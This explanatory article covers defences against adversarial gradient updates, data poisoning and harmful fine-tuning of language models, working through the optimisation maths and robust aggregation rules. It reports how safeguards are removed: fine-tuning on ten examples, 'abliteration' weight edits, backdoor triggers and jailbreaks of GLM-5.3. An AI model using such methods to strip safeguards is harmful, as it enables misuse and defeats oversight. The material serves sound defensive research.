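# Training models to resist adversarial updates, poisoned data and harmful fine-tuning

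## Three ways an adversary can change what a model learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function does something useful, such as continuing a text or answering a question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights, which a program changes a little at a time in response to examples. Anyone who influences those changes can alter how the model behaves afterwards.

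An adversary can change what a model learns in three ways. They can send false updates as a participant in a shared training run, add bad examples to the training data, or download the finished model and train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have developed training methods to resist each of these attacks, and the methods differ mainly because the adversary controls something different in each case.

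### The gradient update

Training starts from a loss function $L(\theta)$, a single number for how badly the model with weights $\theta$ does on some examples. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient update moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

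$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ is the step number and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For example, if a toy model has one weight and the loss $(\theta - 3)^2$, then at $\theta = 1$ the loss is 4 and the gradient is $2(1 - 3) = -4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, and the loss falls to 2.56. More steps bring the weight closer to 3.

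A real training program does the same with billions of weights at once. At each step, it draws a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one and uses the average to update the weights.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage accounts for most of the cost and most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions and to add safeguards, which are trained properties that limit misuse, such as refusing harmful requests. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates the model based on people's judgements of its answers.

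Customers and hobbyists fine-tune models too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the process as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the released weights:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede a conversation), a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the trainer wants. The formula has no term for safety. A safeguard is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and the objective does nothing to preserve it unless the examples require it.

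Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it keeps an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in $W$. The trained pair, called an adapter, is a small file that people can share separately from the model. LoRA makes fine-tuning practical for both ordinary users and attackers.

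### What each adversary controls

Large training runs split the work among many machines, which sometimes belong to different people. In federated learning, for instance, hospitals or phone owners train a common model without pooling their data. Each worker computes a gradient and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the shared weights. A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector in place of an honest gradient. The defender still runs the server and so controls the rule for combining gradients, the learning rate and which workers can join. The defence has to operate at every step, before the server applies the update, because honest workers compute their next gradients from the updated weights.

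Data poisoning gives the adversary less control than a Byzantine worker has, since a Byzantine worker can submit any gradient. The poisoner adds or alters some training examples, but the defender computes the gradients from them honestly, so a poisoned example can contribute only a gradient that some example could produce. The poisoner's advantage is that the bad examples may sit unnoticed in a public source long before anyone trains on them. The aim is often a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so that the model passes ordinary tests. The defender still controls the training algorithm and the selection of data, and can filter examples before training or limit the weight of any one example during training. The defender can also test the model afterwards, but fixing a problem found then may require retraining.

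The third adversary downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available to anyone, and fine-tunes it. The attacker chooses the data, loss function, learning rate and number of steps, and can restart from the original weights whenever an attempt fails. The defender controls only the starting weights and must act before release. Several defences against this adversary therefore treat training as a min-max problem, in which the developer looks for starting weights that resist the attacker's best choice of fine-tuning.

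An attacker who has the weights can change a model's behavior without gradient updates. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "abliteration", a recent method that edits the weights directly to remove a model's ability to refuse. For this reason, researchers often speak of tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's weights or internal activations, with or without training.

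Some providers keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider runs the fine-tuning, so the customer controls the data and little else. When Qi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. The provider can defend the model by inspecting the upload, altering the training procedure and testing the result before giving the customer access to it.

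Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, similarly sort attackers by whether they have access to training data, the weights, or a provider's fine-tuning interface. They also include attackers who publish a backdoored adapter for others to download, in which case the victim is the person doing the fine-tuning. In their tests, a defence built for one stage of the fine-tuning lifecycle seldom worked against attacks from another.

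### Changing the input and changing the model

Most public discussion of AI misuse concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a finished model to ignore its rules. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights $\theta$, so the next user gets the same model, and a provider that runs the model can screen inputs and outputs. A change to the weights persists through every later conversation, and if the model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider can screen its inputs and outputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks as attacks that use data to compromise a model, but its definitions also distinguish poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, which insert samples into training, from jailbreaks, which work through inputs alone.

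An experiment by Qi and colleagues separates the effect of an adversarial input from that of a change in the weights. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt demanding total obedience, a crude jailbreak, and none of its answers to their test requests received the most harmful grade. They then fine-tuned it on ten examples in the same spirit, none of which contained toxic text, and tested it again with the same system prompt. After ten passes over those examples, 87.3% of its answers received that grade, so the safeguard that withstood the prompt alone failed once the weights had also changed slightly.

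### Malicious and benign fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is any fine-tuning that removes a safeguard, whether or not the user intends it. Accidental removal is common. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on explicitly harmful examples, and separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5.

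| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 US cents, and on Llama-2 it took five gradient steps. Benign data did much less damage, but the resulting models still answered a sixth or a third of harmful requests in full, too many to be considered safe. Larger learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend generally made this accidental loss of safety worse.

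These models date from 2023 and the exact rates are out of date, but later studies have found the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects several of them, including one in which training for better step-by-step reasoning increased the risks further. Li and colleagues also found in 2026 tests that purely benign samples could compromise instruction-tuned models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights. If either is right, an update aimed at something else could easily disturb the safety training.

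Intent makes a large difference to the defender, even when the damage looks similar. A well-meaning user has no reason to switch off a safer default, such as a training program that mixes examples of refusal into the data, but an attacker with the weights will. A method that prevents accidental loss of safety behavior may therefore be useful and still offer no protection against an attacker, so any paper that claims resistance needs to specify whether it tested for accidental loss or deliberate attack.

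### Measuring resistance

A model that refuses everything on the day of release has shown nothing about resistance. What counts is its safety after the attack. Write $\theta_0$ for the released weights, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks under consideration, $A(\theta_0)$ for the weights that an attack $A$ produces, and $S$ for a safety score on which higher is better. Resistance is then the score under the worst attack in the set:

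$$R(\theta_0) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} S\big(A(\theta_0)\big)$$

Evaluators read this safety score together with a capability score, because a defence can make a model hard to misuse by damaging it in general. In the extreme case, a developer could overwrite every weight with random noise before release. No modest amount of fine-tuning would then get a competent harmful answer out of the model, but it would produce gibberish and be useless to everyone. A defence that does less damage can still make the model a worse tool for attackers and everyone else.

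The noise example also shows that a model can resist attackers only up to some budget, because an attacker with the resources to pre-train a model from scratch can ignore $\theta_0$.

It helps to measure capability both before the attack, to see how much the defence has reduced the model's usefulness to legitimate users, and after it, to see whether the attacker ended up with a capable model. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over the benign Alpaca data did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, and thought this was probably because overfitting had also impaired the model's ability to answer harmful requests. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing open-weight models against tampering, scores both safety and utility, and searches over training settings for each pairing of attack and model. The search matters because the formula takes a minimum, and a defence that withstands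 an attack with one badly chosen learning rate may still fail with a better one.

Attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully after an attack. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a strict version of it. Attack success rate suits safeguards that consist of refusing. Its weakness is that it depends on a judge, usually another language model, to decide which answers count as harmful, and rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

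Some safeguards instead rely on the model lacking hazardous knowledge. Researchers test these with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing the most dangerous details. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and defenders want the score to stay near that level after an attack. If a model scores 27% at release and 60% after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the safeguard hid the knowledge without removing it.

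The usual capability test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. The noise model would get about 25% on it too. Both tests are proxies, because picking the right option out of four is very different from carrying out a task.

### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the leading open-weight models from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger.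 The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, using its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills alone.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the leading open-weight model in that cybersecurity comparison. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison.

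Many users do not have to remove safeguards themselves, because they can download models that someone else has already stripped. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Michigan Public reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count uploads and do not measure how many people use the models or for what. The developer of one popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing a model's safeguards does not mean anyone will misuse it. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

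## Bilevel optimisation and robust optimisation

To train for the resistance score defined above, a developer has to choose weights while accounting for how an attacker will respond to them. Robust optimisation and bilevel optimisation both address this kind of problem. In robust optimisation, the adversary picks the worst disturbance from a fixed set, while in bilevel optimisation the adversary solves their own optimisation problem, possibly with a different goal. Fine-tuning an open-weight model fits the bilevel description better, but bilevel problems take far more computation to solve. Developers therefore use shortcuts from robust optimisation, some of which are invalid for fine-tuning.

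### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Robust optimisation minimises the largest loss that any allowed disturbance $z$ can cause:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(\theta, z)$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace this formulation to work by Soyster in 1973. It requires a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of possible events but not their probabilities. A low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss for every event in $\mathcal{Z}$, but only for those events. The resulting solutions are cautious because a rare event in the set counts as much as a common one.

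Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that many later training methods for neural networks start from. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

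where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked images.

They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps that raise the loss and moves the image back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The network trained against PGD still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the PGD-trained network classified only 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack.

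PGD may miss the worst change because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were all about equally high. This is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD came close to the true maximum in their setting.

### Inputs, data and weights

Other threats call for other sets. If the worry is that the data will differ from the training sample, the adversary can choose a whole probability distribution $P$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$:

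$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(\theta, z)\big]$$

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible data distributions. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on easy examples and 2.0 on hard ones, and 10% of the training data is hard. Its average loss is 0.38. If $\mathcal{P}$ includes distributions with up to 20% hard examples, the worst average is 0.56, and the developer minimises that instead.

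Early work defined $\mathcal{P}$ by a few summary statistics. In 1958, for example, Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when they know only the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets include implausible ones. Later researchers used all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data, which lets them shrink the set as data accumulates.

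Distributionally robust training prepares a model for a bad distribution it will be used on later. With data poisoning, the bad distribution is already in the training set, and the developer wants good performance on the clean one. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the optimistic version of the problem, which uses the best of the candidate distributions instead of the worst, reproduces many of the estimators statisticians use against contaminated data.

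For an adversary who changes the model, the disturbance goes into the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) writes the problem as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta+\delta, x, y)\big]$$

Choosing a sensible $\mathcal{S}$ is hard. A small set leaves out most real fine-tuning, but a very large one makes the problem impossible to solve, since a big enough change can turn any model into a harmful one. Attackers are limited by their training budget, not by a maximum distance, and the weights they reach depend on the weights they start from.

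### An adversary with a goal of their own

Bilevel optimisation describes this kind of adversary directly. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, give the standard form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; f\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\phi} \; g(\theta, \phi)$$

The developer chooses $\theta$ to minimise the outer loss $f$. The attacker sees $\theta$ and chooses $\phi$, here the fine-tuned weights, to minimise the inner loss $g$. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. A developer who releases open weights is the leader and cannot recall them. In data poisoning, the attacker moves first by planting the data before the developer trains.

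The outcome can depend on who moves first. For example, suppose the attacker and defender each pick a number between −1 and 1, and the defender's loss is the squared difference between the two. If the defender moves second, it can copy the attacker's number for a loss of 0. If the defender moves first, its best choice is 0, and the attacker then picks 1 or −1 for a loss of 1.

A min-max problem is the special case $g = -f$, in which the attacker's objective is the exact opposite of the defender's. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that even image classifiers need different losses for the attacker and the defender. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the same negative-logarithm loss as language models, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is given two altered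 images. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.11 to the correct class and about 0.10 to each of the others. For the second, it assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one. Only the second image is misclassified, but the cross-entropy is 2.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the harmless image. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy.

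The attacker's and developer's goals differ more in harmful fine-tuning. The attacker wants a competent model that answers harmful requests, while the developer is satisfied if the attacked model refuses or answers incorrectly.

### Computing the meta-gradient

To improve the released weights by gradient descent, the developer needs to know how a small change in them would affect the outcome of the attack. This derivative is called the meta-gradient. The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the developer's updates are the outer loop.

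A model with a single weight shows what the calculation involves. The attacker wants the weight to be 3 and minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$ with a step size of 0.5. The developer wants the weight to be near 0 after the attack, so the outer loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_T^2$, where $\theta_T$ is the weight after $T$ attack steps. Each step halves the distance to 3:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.5(\theta_t - 3) = 0.5\,\theta_t + 1.5$$

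From a released weight of $\theta_0 = 0$, one step lands at 1.5. Raising $\theta_0$ slightly raises $\theta_1$ by half as much, so the meta-gradient is $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. For a full model with outer loss $F$ and attacker's step size $\eta$, the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{dF(\theta_T)}{d\theta_0} = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla F(\theta_T)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $t$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. In the example the curvature is 1, so each factor is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

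**Unrolling** computes this product exactly. It runs the inner loop forwards, stores the weights at every step, and then works backwards through them. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) gives the memory needed as the number of steps times the number of weights. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 GB per copy, so 100 steps need 1.4 TB. Checkpointing stores only some of the steps and recomputes the others. *Debiasing a First-order Heuristic for Approximate Bi-level Optimization* (Likhosherstov, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that this cuts memory by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ steps, which still leaves about 140 GB for 100 steps. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) found that unrolling filled a 12 GB graphics processor after about 16 inner steps, even with a four-layer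 image network.

After five attack steps the weight in the example is about 2.91, and the exact meta-gradient is only $2.91 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.09$. The gradient is this small because the attacker has nearly reached 3 and the starting point now hardly affects the result. The developer controls only the starting point, so they can do little to change the result of an attack this long.

**Implicit differentiation** uses only the end of the inner loop. If the attacker trains until $\nabla_\phi g(\theta, \phi^*) = 0$, that equation has to stay true as $\theta$ changes, and differentiating it gives

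$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\, g\big]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, g$$

The method does not store a path, so its memory use does not grow with $T$. It needs an inner problem with one well-defined solution. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex.

A further difficulty is that the attacker's loss does not include the starting weights $\theta_0$. Training to convergence therefore ends at 3 from any starting point, and the derivative of the final weights with respect to $\theta_0$ is zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty for moving away from the start, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\phi - \theta_0)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker in the example would end at $(3 + \theta_0)/2$ and the derivative would be 0.5. They wanted to train models that adapt quickly to new tasks.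 In that setting the same person runs both loops and can include the penalty, but a real attacker can leave it out.

Unrolling can also approximate the derivative of a fully solved inner problem, but the error may grow over the early steps before it shrinks. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, bound the error by an expression with a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of steps and each step shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$, this term almost quadruples by the tenth step and then shrinks towards zero. They show that leaving the early steps out of the derivative reduces both the error and the memory use. This works when the outer variable enters every inner step, as the strength of a penalty does. Starting weights enter only at the beginning, so leaving out the early steps would remove the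 dependence that a defender is trying to measure.

**The first-order approximation** replaces every factor in the product with the identity, leaving only $\nabla F(\theta_T)$. It doesn't require storing the optimisation path or computing second derivatives. In the example, it gives 1.5 after one step, which is twice the exact value, and 2.91 after five steps, which is 32 times the exact value. The sign is still correct, so the developer moves the weight in a useful direction.

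If the attacker's loss has a curvature of 3, even the sign of the first-order meta-gradient is wrong. The factor becomes $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, because each step overshoots the target. From 0, one step lands at 4.5. The exact meta-gradient is −2.25, so gradient descent would raise the released weight, but the first-order one is 4.5, which would lower it. Lowering the released weight to −1 moves the attacked weight from 4.5 up to 5.

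Errors in size also do harm when a developer trains against several attackers at once. Suppose the original attacker is joined by a second, who wants the weight at −3 and has a curvature of 1.6. The two attackers' factors are then 0.5 and 0.2. The exact method settles at a released weight of about −0.93, with an average outer loss of 1.94. The first-order method gives both attackers equal influence and settles at about 1.29, with a loss of 2.30. The loss at 0 was 2.00, so a developer who started there and trained with the first-order method would have made the model less safe.

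*UFO-BLO* (Likhosherstov, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar one-dimensional example, with two tasks and ten inner steps, in which first-order training never reached a point where the true gradient was zero. A year later, Likhosherstov and colleagues proved that for a family of problems, first-order training can end arbitrarily far from any such point. They correct the bias by computing the exact meta-gradient at randomly chosen outer steps, which keeps memory constant but takes more time.

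The approximation sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared published results for model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for finding starting weights that adapt quickly. On a test with 20 kinds of handwritten character and one example of each, the exact version scored 95.8% and the first-order version 89.4%. On a harder set of photographs, the scores were 48.7% and 48.1%, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

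### When Danskin's theorem applies

Adversarial training on images avoids all this expense. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD, treated the altered image as fixed, and took an ordinary gradient. The justification is Danskin's theorem of 1967. Suppose the set $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded and does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta h$ of the loss $h$ is continuous, and a single $\delta^*$ maximises $h(\theta, \delta)$. Then

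$$\nabla_\theta \Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} h(\theta, \delta)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, h(\theta, \delta^*)$$

with $\delta^*$ held constant on the right. A change in $\theta$ does shift the best attack, but at a maximum a small shift in $\delta$ makes no first-order difference to the loss. For instance, $\theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ is largest at $\delta = \theta$, where its value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. The derivative of that value is $\theta$. Holding $\delta$ fixed and differentiating $\theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ gives $\delta$, which is the same number.

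The rule can fail when several attacks tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues inferred from the theorem that the gradient at any one worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* disproves this with a counterexample. A simple case is the loss $\theta_1 + \delta\theta_2$ with $\delta$ between −2 and 2. At $\theta = (0, 0)$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of 0. The gradient at $\delta = 2$ is $(1, 2)$, and a step of size $s$ against it leads to $(-s, -2s)$. The attacker then switches to $\delta = -2$, and the worst loss rises from 0 to $3s$, whereas lowering $\theta_1$ alone would have reduced it.

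The theorem also requires the true maximum of the inner problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a one-layer network in which an attack can stall at a flat point that is not the worst case. The outer gradient is zero there, so training stops. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which solves the inner problem only approximately, but reports that networks trained with it are robust in practice.

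A fine-tuning run that stops after $T$ steps is much further from meeting the conditions. The attacked weights are $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the total change the attacker made. If $\delta$ were the worst change in a fixed set, the developer could hold it constant and use $\nabla F(\theta_0 + \delta)$, which is the first-order approximation. But the attacker minimises their own loss rather than maximising the developer's. They also stop partway, so a small shift in $\delta$ still changes the outcome. Finally, $\delta$ depends on the starting weights. In the example, one attack step moves the weight by 1.5 if it starts at 0 and by 3 if it starts at −3.

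*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses the first-order approximation anyway, because differentiating through a simulated attack on a large language model may not be feasible.

### Horizon overfitting

Even an exact meta-gradient only describes the attack that the developer simulated. In the one-weight example, a developer who simulates a single attack step will find that −3 is a perfect released weight, since one step takes it to 0, but an attacker can take more steps. A defence overfits to the horizon when it works for the number of steps used in training but fails against longer attacks.

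| Released weight | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| −6.6 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| −21 | −9 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A released weight of −21 puts the attacked weight exactly on target after three steps, but far from it after one. The developer can treat the number of steps as part of the attacker's choice and minimise the worst result over one, two or three steps. This gives a released weight of −6.6, which keeps the attacked weight within 1.8 of the target. A fourth step still takes it to 2.4, and whatever the released weight, an attacker who keeps taking steps will approach 3. Resisting more steps also requires starting further away. To be at 0 after ten steps, the weight would have to start at −3,069, and a real model that far from its useful settings would probably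 be useless to everyone.

Real training runs show related failures. Wu, Ren and colleagues' *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) used simulated runs of 100 steps to choose learning rates for much longer runs, and the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network against a one-step attack, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0% under seven-step PGD. Tamirisa and colleagues found that one choice of outer loss raised the simulated attacker's loss only for the first few steps, after which the attacker's loss quickly fell again.

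Simulating longer attacks makes a first-order meta-gradient more accurate, but not exact. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the gradient's relative error for small learning rates, assuming that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate. One part of the bound shrinks to zero as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, but the other part grows with the length of the real attack, even when the two lengths match.

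## Combining gradients when some contributors are hostile

Unlike a developer who releases open weights, a server that trains a model using gradients from outside contributors can respond to an attack at every training step. Most defences against Byzantine workers therefore change how the server combines the gradients, rather than changing the loss function.

In the simplest scheme, the server averages the gradients from its $n$ workers and uses the average to update the weights. In federated learning, the server has no access to the workers' data, so it can't check a gradient by recomputing it. To save communication, workers often take several steps locally and send only the total change in the weights, but the server still has to combine these changes.

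Averaging gives each worker unlimited influence. Suppose five workers report the gradient for one weight as 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50. The average is −9.2, so the server takes a large step in the wrong direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that any fixed weighted sum has the same problem, because a hostile worker whose report has nonzero weight can make the sum equal any vector.

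### Median and trimmed mean

The median of the five reports is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest and averages the other three, is about 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied both rules to whole gradients, one weight at a time. Either rule can tolerate any hostile share below one half, but to use the trimmed mean, the server has to know roughly how many hostile workers to expect, since it must trim at least that share from each end. Both rules take little compute, because the server only sorts $n$ numbers for each weight.

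In one test of the median and the trimmed mean, the MNIST digits were split among 40 machines, two of which trained on wrong labels. With plain averaging, those two machines reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Suppose each worker has $N$ examples from the same distribution and a share $\delta$ of the workers is hostile. For strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean leaves an error in the final weights of the order of

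$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

and no rule can improve on how this depends on $\delta$, $n$ and $N$. The second term is ordinary sampling noise. With 100 workers, a hostile share of 10% adds about as much error as the noise does. The median has an extra term of $1/N$, which is small when each worker has plenty of data.

The formula leaves out the number of weights, $d$, which matters a great deal for neural networks. Yin and colleagues' full bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to $d$, and their proof for the median applies only when there are more workers than weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best possible if the only assumption is a limit on the gradients' covariance. For a model with a million weights,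 that is a factor of 1,000. Rules with better guarantees existed, but many were too slow for large models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduces what it calls the first rule to combine strong error bounds with a running time that grows almost linearly.

### Krum

A coordinate-wise median can produce a vector unlike any gradient the workers sent. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, instead selects one worker's whole gradient. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ workers are hostile. For each gradient, it computes the squared distances to all the others and adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest. It then uses the gradient with the lowest total.

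With the five reports above and $f = 1$, each score is the sum of two squared distances. A report of 1.0 scores $0^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.01$, the reports of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −50 scores over 5,000, so the server uses 1.0. The score must leave out the largest distances, because otherwise two colluding workers could defeat the rule, one by dragging the centre of the reports away and the other by reporting that centre.

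Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so 25 workers can include up to 11 hostile ones. The server must compare every pair of workers, which takes time proportional to $n^2(d + \log n)$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step and raises the tolerance to any $f$ below $n/2$, but the guarantee weakens quickly near that limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared error of a similar version at 6.75 times the honest workers' variance when 10% of workers are hostile, and 153 times when 49% are.

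The original proof also assumes that honest workers' gradients are close to one another. With 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, the typical distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true gradient must be less than about one eleventh of the true gradient's length. Gradients get shorter as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee eventually stops holding unless workers use larger and larger batches.

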